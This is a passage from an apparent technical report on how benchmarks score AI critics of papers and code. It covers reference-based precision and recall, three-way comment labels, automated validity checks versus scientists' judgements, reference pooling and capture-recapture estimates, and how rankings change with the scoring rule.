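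Recall is more informative when we know that some of the reference objections matter. Luo and colleagues separately scored 51 objections that explained why the code had failed its task's official tests. Recall on these rose from 22.90% to 40.40% when reviewers had the agent's record, a much larger gain than on the rest. This makes it more likely that the record helps reviewers find serious faults, though a model decided which objections explained a failure.

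### Adding a third label

Kumar's code-review benchmark keeps precision but divides the critic's comments into three groups instead of two:

- A *confirmed* comment identifies the same problem as a human reviewer's comment.
- A *plausible* comment is correct about the visible code and raises a reasonable concern, but no human comment matches it.
- A *fabricated* comment makes a false claim, such as describing a bug that doesn't exist, or refers to code the critic wasn't shown.

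The score for a pull request combines eight quantities:

score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × alignment + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess plausible comments

Alignment measures how similar the matched comments are in meaning, and efficiency is the share of the critic's comments that are confirmed. Actionability loses 80% of its value if the critic has no confirmed comments. The last penalty applies when more than 70% of the comments are plausible. Scores are clipped to the range 0 to 1.

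A plausible comment avoids the penalty for fabrication, but it still lowers efficiency. It may lower precision as well, since the paper doesn't explain whether plausible comments count there. Suppose a critic has made two comments, both confirmed, and adds two more that match nothing. If the other quantities stay the same, the score falls by these amounts:

| The two new comments | If precision ignores plausible comments | If precision counts them as misses |
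|---|---|---|
| Both plausible | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Both fabricated | 0.275 | 0.275 |

So the third label reduces the penalty for valid objections by somewhere between about half and nine tenths, but doesn't remove it.

The 70% limit can also penalise a critic whose comments are all valid. Kumar asked critics for four to six comments per pull request, and a pull request needed only two substantive human comments to enter the benchmark. If a critic made six valid comments and two matched the human ones, its plausible share would be 67%, just under the limit. If only one matched, the share would be 83% and the critic would lose marks. The limit is presumably meant to discourage padding, but the formula penalises a thorough review in the same way.

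There is limited evidence that the grader applies the labels correctly. Kumar used the published criteria to relabel 30 comments, ten for each label, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 25 (kappa 0.75). With only 30 comments, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. A second model relabelled 127 comments and agreed with the first on 78.7% (kappa 0.616).

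CR-Bench-v2, whose references each describe one known bug, also has three labels. Pereira and colleagues call them bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, and they report two separate scores instead of combining everything into one. The detection rate is the share of pull requests where at least one comment identifies the known bug. The usefulness rate is:

usefulness = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

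Keeping the scores separate can expose a weakness that a combined score could hide. For example, Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

The usefulness rate itself, however, depends heavily on who does the grading. Pereira and colleagues gave the same set of GPT-5.2's comments to three graders, each with three versions of the instructions. The usefulness rates were:

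| Grader | Balanced instructions | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.8% | 41.1% | 15.4% |

The share of comments counted as useful ranged from 15.4% to 99.1% across the nine cases, although the comments were identical. Two of the three graders were harshest with the instructions that were meant to be lenient. The detection rate varied far less, from 21.8% to 31.0%.

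A likely reason is that the graders never saw the code under review. The prompt contains a description of the known bug, the names of the files changed in the fix, and the comment with its file and line number. That is enough to judge whether the comment describes the known bug, but not whether a comment about something else is true. For example, one of GPT-5.2's comments warned that a change to Django, a web framework, would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7. This matters only if that branch of Django supports such old versions, which the graders couldn't tell from the prompt. A human annotator labelled the comment noise.

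The balanced instructions also tell the grader to label a comment "noise" only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise to accept it as valid. A usefulness rate from this prompt measures how reasonable the comments sound more than whether they are valid.

### Using the reference only for recall

A cleaner solution is to use the reference only for recall and to base precision on a proper validity check. Recall keeps its usual definition, and precision becomes:

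precision = objections that pass the validity check / all the critic's objections

PeerReview Bench and PaperCritic both work this way, each judging the critic's objections by the criteria it uses for its references. PeerReview Bench requires an objection to be "fully positive", Kim and colleagues' term for one that gets full marks on all three of the scientists' criteria. A model judges this with access to the paper, its figures and code, and a web search. PaperCritic requires an objection to be sound and substantial.

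In the earlier example of a paper with 12 valid objections, Critic A found eight and Critic B found three, but B scored a higher F1 (0.75 to 0.43) because each critic had only three objections that matched the reference. If precision instead counts every valid objection, A has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, which raises its F1 to 0.77, while B's stays at 0.75.

That removes the penalty, but A still gets almost no credit for finding more than twice as many real problems. It leads narrowly because it is slightly more accurate. Its five valid objections that the reference lacks can't raise recall, which Ryu and colleagues describe as coverage of known concerns rather than of every valid one.

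Their precision formula also rewards repeating valid objections, because it scores each objection separately. A critic with one valid objection and one invalid one could raise its precision from 1/2 to 4/5 by repeating the valid one three more times. Kumar's redundancy penalty addresses this, and a benchmark could easily combine it with a validity check.

A benchmark could also give critics direct credit for valid objections outside the reference, such as 1 point for a matched objection and 0.1 for a valid unmatched one. A would then get 3.5 points and B would get 3. But someone has to choose these weights, and with this choice a critic needs ten valid unmatched objections to score as much as it gets for one matched objection.

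When Ryu and colleagues trained a critic by rewarding each objection individually, it reached an F1 of 37.1, compared with 45.1 when the reward was the F1 of the whole review. The individually rewarded critic also wrote its objections one after another instead of all at once, so the reward may not have caused the lower score.

### How the automated check compares with scientists

A model that checks whether objections are valid may not know the field, which is the problem references were supposed to solve. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists and the automated check both judged reviews written by the same three models, so comparing their judgments can show how much this matters.

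| Critic | Fully positive, scientists | Fully positive, automated check | Difference (points) | Objections per review, expert study | Objections per review, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 28.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 22.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The comparison is fair only if the two columns of percentages cover similar reviews. The scientists rated reviews of 82 papers, and the benchmark has 78. Those 78 almost certainly come from the same 82, since calculating the benchmark's recall score requires the scientists' ratings of the human reviews. Dropping a few papers can't explain the gap for GPT-5.2, because even if it had scored zero on every dropped paper, its average on the others would be only about 63%.

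The last two columns suggest that the reviews were also the same, or at least that the models wrote them under the same conditions. The expert figures are estimates from the published totals, which count papers with two raters twice. An exact comparison would need both sets of judgements for each objection, but most of the gap probably comes from the judging.

Scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's objections correct, before considering whether they were significant or well evidenced. The automated check passed 88.9% as correct, significant and well evidenced, so it must have been more lenient than the scientists on correctness as well as significance.

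This seems at first to conflict with the tests Kim and colleagues ran before adopting the check. They gave three models the 908 objections that two scientists had rated and counted how often each model agreed with the first scientist.

| Rater compared with the first scientist | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
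| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

The models did about as well as a second scientist. But disagreements between raters can push up a critic's average if they all go in one direction rather than cancelling out, and the share of objections the raters agree on doesn't distinguish these two cases.

There are signs of such a bias. Both scientists had rejected 36 of the 908 objections as incorrect, and GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of those. Ten of the 13 came from AI reviewers, and GPT-5.4 seems to have accepted them because of their precise technical language. In one case, a Gemini model objected that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because of a known problem with data on relative abundances. GPT-5.4 accepted the objection even though the paper had a correction for that problem.

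GPT-5.4 was often too strict with human reviewers, who write less formally. Of the 41 objections it wrongly rejected as incorrect, 29 came from human reviewers. One reviewer asked for sample sizes to appear "in a consistent manner", and GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually gave them in the text. Both scientists sided with the reviewer, whose complaint was about consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest having the checker split an objection into separate claims and judge each one, which would probably help with cases like this.

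Disagreements about significance could matter even more. For 298 of the 908 objections, the two scientists agreed that the objection was correct but disagreed about how significant it was. A checker that always sided with the more favourable of the two would pass far more objections than a typical scientist, without contradicting both. This is only a possible explanation, because when GPT-5.4 clearly misjudged an objection's significance, its rating was more often too low than too high.

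Adding more models to the check wouldn't necessarily expose the bias, because the three models seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists'. They agreed with one another on significance for 85% to 89% of objections, but with the scientists for only 54% to 65%.

The automated check ranked the three critics in the same order as the scientists did. But it widened the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro from about 10 points to 36, so its precision figures are a poor estimate of how many objections a scientist would endorse. Kim and colleagues also advise caution when the critic and the checker belong to the same model family.

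Validity checks can be more stable than the one in CR-Bench-v2. When Ryu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, precision changed by less than six points for each of the three critics they retested. Their graders could read the paper, which probably helped. Stability doesn't rule out a bias that both graders share, though. The researchers also found that training a critic with a less capable model checking soundness lowered the critic's precision by 27.0 points and its recall by 17.8.

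### Skipping topics the reference doesn't cover

Deng and colleagues' CoCoReviewBench avoids judging some unmatched objections by ignoring any topic that the paper's human reviewers didn't discuss. If no reviewer mentioned ethics, the critic's objections about ethics don't count for or against it.

This takes little work and prevents the most obvious unfairness, but it leaves nearly 14 of the benchmark's 23 topics unscored on an average paper. Statistical rigour is unscored in four papers out of five, so in those papers a critic gets no credit for finding serious statistical errors and no penalty for inventing them.

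The reference can also miss objections within the topics that count. Suppose the only human objection to a paper's experiments is that they lack a comparison with an older method. The experiments then count as a covered topic. A critic that finds test data among the training data has found a much worse problem, but nothing in the reference matches it.

Kim and colleagues' data suggest that such gaps are common. For 43.8% of one human reviewer's objections, a second human reviewer had criticised the same part of the paper, such as the same figure or claim. For only 25.8% had the second reviewer made the same criticism. So even when the second reviewer criticised the same part, they missed the first reviewer's point about two times in five. A topic like "design of the experiments" is much broader than a single figure, so a reviewer who criticises something within it can miss even more.

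### Pooling objections from several critics

Another approach is to make the reference more complete by collecting objections from many sources. Researchers who test search engines face the same difficulty, because nobody can read millions of documents to find all those relevant to a query. At the Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, organisers merge the top results from all participating systems into a pool, and assessors judge only the documents in it. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant.

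A benchmark for critiques can do the same by merging objections from several people and models, checking each one, and keeping those that pass. Ryu and colleagues did a version of this by adding GPT-5.2's objections to those of human reviewers. Pooling improves recall as well as precision, because a critic can get credit for problems the human reviewers missed.

PeerReview Bench already has the ratings needed for a larger reference pool. One in eight AI objections got full marks and had no human counterpart. Adding these would give each paper about 1.6 more reference objections, or somewhat fewer after removing duplicates.

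More models add less than their number suggests, because they tend to notice the same things. One AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of a human reviewer's objections. If three AI reviewers had found objections independently of one another, together they would have recovered:

1 − (1 − 0.271)³ = 0.61

They actually recovered 46.3%. Human reviewers overlap much less, so adding another one would probably make the pool more varied than adding another model would, but it would cost much more.

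Varying what a model sees can also help. In one of Luo and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol found 129 of 355 reference objections when it could use the agent's record and 99 when it couldn't. Only 71 objections appeared in both reviews, so together the reviews found 157.

Pooling is known from search-engine testing to favor the systems that contributed to the pool. Their results have been judged, while a new system's results may fall outside the pool and count as errors. In a benchmark for critiques, a new critic that finds original problems would be at the same disadvantage. A model that supplied references would also get credit for agreeing with itself, unless the benchmark removes its contributions before scoring it.

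The remedy is to judge each new critic's unmatched objections and add the valid ones to the pool. The scientists in the study of *Nature*-family papers spent an average of a little over seven minutes on each rating. At that rate, rating a new critic that raised 4.2 objections per paper on the 82 papers would take about 42 hours of expert time. Rating only the roughly one quarter of objections without a human counterpart would take about 11 hours. The real saving would be smaller, because the scientists would still have to read the papers. Each addition to the pool also changes the recall of every earlier critic, so those scores would have to be recalculated.

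### Estimating how much is missing

Even a large pool doesn't show how many valid objections nobody has raised. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture. Liu and colleagues applied a related but more elaborate method, the Chao2 estimate, to NeurIPS reviews.

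With two reviewers in place of two catches, the formula is:

total = first reviewer's objections × second reviewer's objections / objections both raised

In Kim and colleagues' study, a human review contained 8.8 objections on average, and a second reviewer also raised 25.8% of them, or about 2.27. The estimated total is therefore 8.8 × 8.8 / 2.27, or about 34 objections per paper. If each reviewer finds 25.8% of the total, three reviewers together would find 1 − 0.742³, or 59%, so a reference based on three reviews would contain about 20 of the 34.

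The estimate assumes that every objection is equally easy to find and that reviewers work independently, and neither assumption is realistic. Some faults are obvious, and reviewers who notice the same obvious faults overlap more than chance would predict, which makes the estimate too low. The error can be large. If a paper had 8 obvious problems that each reviewer had a 50% chance of raising, and 85 obscure ones that each reviewer had a 5.6% chance of raising, each reviewer would raise about 8.8 objections and share about 2.27 with the other, as in the real data. But the paper would have 93 problems, not the estimated 34.

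Specialisation has the opposite effect. Journal editors often choose reviewers with different expertise. Suppose a statistician and a chemist each raise nine objections and share only one. The formula gives 9 × 9 / 1, or 81. If each had found everything wrong in their own field, the true total would be 17.

Invalid objections usually make the estimate too high as well, because two reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If 15% of each reviewer's objections were invalid and none of the invalid ones overlapped, each reviewer would have about 7.5 valid objections, with 2.27 in common, and the estimate would fall from 34 to about 25. Shared mistakes would weaken this effect because they add to the overlap.

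The total also depends on what counts as a match. If two objections match whenever they concern the same part of the paper, the overlap rises to 43.8% and the total falls to about 20, but it is then closer to a count of faulty parts than of separate objections. Review length also varies widely. The longest review had 72 objections and the median was 7. Using the median with the same overlap would give a total of about 27.

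Liu and colleagues' method, which partly allows for objections that are hard to find, implied that one NeurIPS reviewer raises only 6.4% of the possible issues, about a quarter of the share estimated here. The two estimates use different papers and split reviews differently, but a gap this large is a good reason to treat 34 as a rough guide.

Such an estimate can show readers that a critic with 50% recall, which found half of the known objections, may have found a much smaller share of the valid ones. It can't correct an individual critic's precision, because it doesn't identify which unmatched objections are valid. A benchmark also can't scale up every critic's precision by the same amount, because human reviews don't cover every critic's objections equally well. Three human reviewers would be expected to cover 59% of another human's objections, but human reviews covered 74.0% of the AI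 reviewers' objections. The right adjustment depends on what each critic tends to notice, and someone has to check the critic's objections against the paper to find that out.

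## How model rankings change with the scoring rule

Several leaderboards score the same critiques in more than one way, and a model can rank first under one scoring rule and last under another.

### Word overlap

The sharpest reversal is in CoCoReviewBench (Deng et al., 2026), which scored reviews by 18 models with both its own grader and older text-similarity measures. BLEU measures how many of the critic's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing other words in between, and converts its length into an F1 score.

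Neither measure depends on whether a criticism is true. Suppose the reference critique for the jazz answer is "Glenn Miller recorded the song in 1939". The critique "Glenn Miller recorded the song in 1925" shares six of its seven words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.86. The critique "this track dates from 1939" has the right year but shares only one word, so it gets 2 × 1 / (5 + 7), or 0.17.

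The table gives scores and ranks for some of the models. The last column is the average score, out of 5, from Deng and colleagues' grader.

| Critic | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 (18th) | 12.48 (18th) | 3.85 (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.78 (8th) | 16.42 (9th) | 3.61 (3rd) |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 2.27 (2nd) | 17.68 (5th) | 3.14 (10th) |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 2.12 (4th) | 18.75 (2nd) | 3.05 (13th) |
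| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.32 (1st) | 18.79 (1st) | 2.96 (17th) |

GPT-5.2 ranked last on both overlap measures but first with the grader. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, had nearly the opposite rankings.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the older measures reward similar wording more than correct or useful criticism. OpenReviewer and CycleReviewer were trained on human reviews, so they have probably picked up reviewers' usual phrases. That doesn't explain the scores of the Llama model, which had no special training on human reviews.

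Breadth may also lower GPT-5.2's overlap scores. Its reviews covered 84% as many topics as all of a paper's human reviewers together, compared with 65% for Llama-3.3-70B and 48% for CycleReviewer-8B. The overlap measures compare a critique with one human review at a time and keep the best score. Text about topics missing from that review is likely to lower the critique's score.

BERTScore, which uses numerical representations of words to compare meaning instead of exact wording, still ranked GPT-5.2 only 15th. It also moved Llama-3.1-8B from third place on both BLEU and ROUGE-L to last.

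The grader's ranking is more believable, but the grader was GPT-5-Mini, which ranked GPT-5.2 first and itself second. Two Gemini models came next, so the general order is plausible, but the size of GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect a bias toward the grader's own model family. The average also obscures differences between criteria. On clarity alone, CycleReviewer-70B came first and GPT-5.2 tied for seventh.

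Word overlap is a poor training target too. Ryu and colleagues trained one critic to maximise its ROUGE score against good reference objections. Its F1 was at most 23.7, compared with 45.1 for PaperCritic, which started from the same base model.

### Precision, recall and the cap

PeerReview Bench, which Kim and colleagues released in May 2026, bases precision on a validity check and recall on human objections. The main results cover 12 models, each limited to five objections per paper. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with a limit of 15 objections per paper.

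| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Objections per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.49 | 38.39 | 50.89 | 4.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.47 | 39.00 | 50.46 | 4.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.92 | 32.28 | 47.37 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.35 | 37.65 | 44.14 | 4.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.81 | 26.55 | 41.38 | 3.60 |
| GPT-5.4, limit of 15 | 95.46 | 42.32 | 58.64 | 7.35 |

With the limit of five, GPT-5.4 came first on precision and tenth on recall, while Gemini 3.0 Pro came last on precision and third on recall. Claude Opus 4.5 led on neither but had the highest F1. Every model had lower recall than precision, so the F1 ranking mostly follows recall.

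The cap is one reason recall was so low. The first 50 papers in the benchmark have 473 reference objections, or about 9.5 each. If each objection from a critic could match at most one of these, five perfect objections would give a recall of about 53% and an F1 of about 0.69. GPT-5.4 made 3.6 objections per paper, which would limit its recall to about 38%.

When the limit rose from five objections to 15, GPT-5.4's F1 increased from 41.38 to 58.64. This moved it from tenth place to a higher score than any model had achieved under the limit of five. It made roughly twice as many objections as before, even though it had not used up its original allowance, and its precision didn't fall. But Kim and colleagues raised the limit only for GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't show that it is a better critic than Claude Opus 4.5, which might also have improved.

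More objections don't always help. Kim and colleagues ran the reviewing system OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 and no limit on objections, and it made 18.64 per paper. Its recall was 40.98, only two points higher than the same model's recall in their own system with a limit of five, and its precision was 14 points lower. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the lack of a limit may not explain the whole difference.

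A scoring rule that ignores precision favors systems that make many comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026) planted errors in papers and measured how many each system found, and OpenAIReview ranked first throughout. The paper acknowledges that this measure may undervalue two systems that report only their five to ten most important comments.

### The same models with the opposite profile

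On PaperSound-23K, leading models looked thorough but unreliable. In results from November 2026, Claude Opus 5 found 73.8% of the reference objections, but only 29.3% of its own objections passed the validity check. Two Gemini models were scored on both tests, and their profiles changed in the same direction, so the change does not necessarily mean that newer models have become less careful.

| Critic | Precision, PeerReview Bench | Recall, PeerReview Bench | Precision, PaperSound-23K | Recall, PaperSound-23K |
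|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.46 | 31.99 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.55 | 13.92 | 24.8 | 44.4 |

Precision fell by more than half for both models, while recall rose by 20 and 30 points. Some of this may be because the papers come from different fields, but the differences in definitions would produce the same pattern.

When measuring precision, PeerReview Bench counts a correct, well-evidenced objection if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. Ryu and colleagues require an objection to raise at least a moderate doubt about a main claim or its central evidence. A fair complaint that the methods section lacks detail could meet the first standard but not the second. Among the sound objections in PaperSound-23K, 94.6% were clearly related to a main claim, but only 49.2% were serious enough to count.

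High recall is easier to achieve on PaperSound-23K than on PeerReview Bench because GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the reference objections in PaperSound-23K, whereas PeerReview Bench uses only human-written ones. AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms much more often than they repeat a human's, so a model's criticisms should match AI-written references more often.

The caps on the number of objections have a similar effect. PaperSound-23K allows eight objections and has about six reference critiques per paper, so a critic can cover all of them. Claude Opus 5 used all eight, which gave it a good chance of finding the known problems but probably lowered its precision on papers with few serious faults.

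The grader also affects recall. When Ryu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, Claude Opus 5's recall fell from 73.8% to 54.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 55.2% to 34.1%, while PaperCritic fell only from 51.4% to 50.3%. DeepSeek therefore had higher recall than PaperCritic when GPT-5.4 was the grader, but much lower recall when Gemini was.

Even the F1 scores aren't quite comparable. Kim and colleagues' figures equal the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Ryu and colleagues average the F1 scores of individual papers, which gives Claude Opus 5 39.1. The first method would give it 41.9.

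### Code review

In CR-Bench-v2 (November 2026), Gemini Code Assist ranked third of nine systems by usefulness rate (78.0%) but eighth by detection rate (8.1%). A tool could have a usefulness rate of 100% and a detection rate of zero if it made one sensible comment on every pull request but never mentioned the known bug.

Usefulness rates varied much more between graders than usefulness rankings did. Pereira and colleagues used three graders, which put Gemini Code Assist's usefulness at 98.1%, 77.7% and 58.1% but always ranked it third or fourth. First place on detection depended on the grader. When both models revised their own reviews, GPT-5-mini narrowly beat GPT-5.2 on average, but one grader put GPT-5.2 ahead by four points.

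Rankings can also change when precision and recall stay fixed, because someone has to decide how much each one matters. F1 is one case of a more general formula:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score favours precision when β is below 1 and recall when β is above 1. Zhang and colleagues calculated three versions of this score for 11 code-review tools in CodeReviewBench, using data from March and April 2026. They defined precision as the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on, and recall as the share of developer-fixed issues that the tool had raised.

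| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank on F0.5 | Rank on F1 | Rank on F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Codex | 67.4% | 33.7% | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Sourcery | 58.3% | 47.0% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

As recall gains weight, CodeRabbit rises from eighth to first and Greptile drops from second to seventh. The weight on recall also changes the order of PaperCritic and Claude Opus 5 on PaperSound-23K. When F-scores are computed from each model's average precision and recall, PaperCritic leads by 49.3 to 41.9 on F1, but Claude Opus 5 leads by 56.6 to 50.5 on F2.

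Zhang and colleagues also scored the tools against 136 issues that experts had identified in 50 pull requests. The precision rankings from this list and from developers' actions had a correlation of 0.69, but the F1 rankings had a correlation of −0.05. F1 mostly follows the lower of precision and recall, which was recall when developers' actions were the standard and usually precision when the expert list was. The F1 rankings differed because tools that do well on one of these measures often do badly on the other.

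In a separate test, experts judged 150 of the tools' comments without knowing how developers had responded. They found that 60.7% identified real issues. Across the 11 tools, this expert-judged accuracy correlated with automated precision at 0.688, which suggests that developers' actions carry information about quality.

The samples were too small to separate tools with similar scores, as the experts saw between six and 32 comments from each. Cursor came first with six of its seven comments judged accurate, and one more error would have put it level with Greptile. The test also did not measure recall, because the experts judged only the comments the tools wrote. CodeRabbit was in the bottom two on both measures but ranks first on F2.

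### What to look up before comparing two scores

PaperCritic and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same F1 on PeerReview Bench (58.7 and 58.64), but they were tested under different conditions, so the scores don't show that they are equally good critics. Ryu and colleagues tested PaperCritic on 50 of the 78 papers and allowed it eight objections, while GPT-5.4 had a limit of 15. They gave PaperCritic only the main text and figure captions, but kept reference critiques that depended on an appendix. GPT-5.4 could read the supplementary files and source code.

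Differences like these rarely appear on a leaderboard, so a reader has to look for them in the paper:

- The source of the reference, including who wrote it and what they were looking for. It is also worth checking for commercial interests. Two of the researchers behind CodeReviewBench work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks, and its expert list builds on data from both companies, which the team audited and revised.
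- The matching rule. CodeReviewBench accepts partial overlap, while PaperSound-23K requires the critic's objection to be at least as specific as the reference's.
- The treatment of unmatched objections. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, precision is the share of AI comments that match a human concern, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 93.81 on PeerReview Bench.
- The cap on objections, and how many the critic actually made. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same limit, but Claude made about a fifth more objections.
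- The grader, including what it could read and whether it belongs to the same family as a critic or the model that wrote the references. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reference comments in CR-Bench-v2, and one of the three graders was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

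## Critique ability or agreement with the annotator

A critic may score well against a reference because it is good at finding faults, or only because it tends to raise the same faults as these particular annotators. The two usually go together, because experts tend to be right about the work they review. They differ when an annotator overlooks something, makes a mistake or cares unusually much about one issue.

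The score alone can't separate the two explanations, but they predict different results when part of the test changes:

| Change | If the score reflects critique ability | If it reflects agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotators write the references | Critics keep roughly the same order | The order depends on the annotators |
| The references contain wrong objections | Good critics' scores fall | Critics that share the annotators' mistakes keep their scores |
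| Someone uses the critiques to fix the work | Higher-scoring critiques lead to better fixes | Higher-scoring critiques help no more than others |
| The critic reviews another kind of work | Its skill largely carries over | It loses its advantage |

Most scores probably reflect some of both, so the evidence is mainly useful for judging how much of each.

### Agreement with human ratings

CriticEval's main evidence that its grader's scores measure critique ability is that they correlate with human ratings. Three people rated critiques written by four models, and Lan and colleagues had other models grade the same critiques with and without the reference critique. The table shows each grader's correlation with the human ratings. The average human's correlation was 0.79.

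| Grader | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude-instant | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The reference critiques helped the three better graders about equally and hardly helped GPT-3.5-turbo. If they helped only by letting a grader compare wording, GPT-3.5-turbo should have benefited too, because comparing wording is easy. The better graders were probably using the references' assessments of the answers.

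How much this proves depends on whether the human raters also saw the references. If they did, people and GPT-4 were both judging how close a critique came to the same text, and they would agree more for that reason alone. Lan and colleagues don't say whether they did, but they list what annotators examined as the question, the answer, the critique and, for maths and programming, a correct solution, with no mention of a reference critique.

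In a second experiment, three annotators scored 450 outputs by five models, and the results cover corrected answers and comparisons of two answers. The annotators followed the same protocol as GPT-4, so they presumably saw the reference. GPT-4's correlation with them was 0.82 for corrections and 0.70 for comparisons, while the average human reached 0.87 and 0.77. That is 94% and 92% of the human level, compared with 84% in the first experiment. Lan and colleagues conclude that critiques of single answers are harder to judge. But GPT-4 would also come closer to the human level if the annotators had the reference in the second experiment and not in the first.

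The human ratings can also be wrong. In one published example, a user asks how to detail a car, which means cleaning it thoroughly. The answer tells the user to remove the fuel tank, doors and roof and take the engine apart. The critique being graded calls this a comprehensive guide to detailing a car and suggests adding that the car should be washed first. Three human raters gave this critique a 6, a 5 and a 4, apparently on a seven-point scale. A grader that correctly gave this useless critique a low score would have disagreed with all three.

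Agreement with people also varied by task. Across all the models that Lan and colleagues tested as graders, the correlation averaged 0.23 on maths and programming but only 0.03 on the five language tasks. Many of these graders were weak, so GPT-4's figures must be much higher. Still, the gap suggests that the validation is stronger for tasks with right or wrong answers than for chat and translation, where annotators have more freedom in what to criticise.

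### Whether higher-scoring critiques lead to better fixes

A more direct test is whether a model can use the critiques to correct the work. Lan and colleagues had two models revise faulty maths and programming answers with critiques from three sources. The last two columns show how often the revised answers were right.

| Source of the critiques | Critiques' average score | Revised by InternLM2-20B | Revised by Llama2-70B |
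|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| CriticEval's references | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

Both models did better as the critiques' scores rose, and Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores reflect real critique ability. The trend is less convincing because the gains in success rate are not proportional to the increases in score. The 7.53 is probably a mistake, since the paper's detailed results list 5.01 as InternLM2-20B's average on these tasks and 7.53 as GPT-4's. Using 5.01, the first step adds 2.8 points to the critiques' score and only about 3 percentage points to InternLM2-20B's success rate, while the next adds 3.0 points and 40 percentage points.

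A likely reason for the jump is that GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the references. A critique can give away the solution without referring to an answer key. For example, "the discount applies before tax, so the total is 42" leaves the reviser little to work out. A critic working only from the faulty answer might not be able to write that. The experiment therefore shows that well-informed critiques are useful, but not that an unaided critic scoring close to 8 would help as much.

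The two model-written sets of critiques may not have helped. When Lan and colleagues asked all their models to revise maths and programming answers without any critique, an average of 14.44% of the revised answers were right, compared with 13.01% when the models used their own critiques. We don't have either reviser's own result without a critique, so we can't tell whether 10.33% was an improvement for InternLM2-20B.

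The Llama2-70B column is also doubtful. In the paper's task-by-task results, the model's success rate with the reference critiques is 6.67%, not 42.34%. If the lower figure is right, even the reference critiques barely helped the model.

On the language tasks, where no program can check the result, GPT-4 scored the corrections against reference corrections. InternLM2-20B's scores rose from 5.71 to 5.80 to 7.48 as the critiques improved. But GPT-4 had drafted the reference critiques and the reference corrections one after the other. A model that followed a reference critique would produce a correction close to the reference one, which could raise its score even if the critique were no better than the others.

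A stronger version of this experiment would use critiques from many unaided critics, with scores spread across the whole scale, and include revisions made without a critique. If the success rate rose steadily with the score, it would be hard to explain the scores as mere agreement with annotators.

### How a competent critic can get a low score

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's objections, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%. A reference recall of 27% is about what a qualified colleague would get, so readers should compare a critic's recall with that level instead of with 100%.

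A critic can exceed the human level by finding more faults, making more objections or learning what reviewers habitually say. But wrong objections in the reference limit the recall of a critic that makes no mistakes. If 15% of the reference objections are wrong, a critic can't get a recall above 85% without repeating some of the annotators' errors.

There is some evidence that recall reflects more than shared habits. Kim and colleagues estimate that one AI reviewer recovered 36.3% of the human objections that got full marks from the scientists, compared with 26.9% of all human objections (a slightly different estimate from the 27.1% above). About 40% of the ratings of the top- and lowest-rated reviewers' objections were full marks. If that holds for all the human reviewers, the AI reviewer's recall on the remaining objections was:

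(26.9 − 0.40 × 36.3) / 0.60 = 21%

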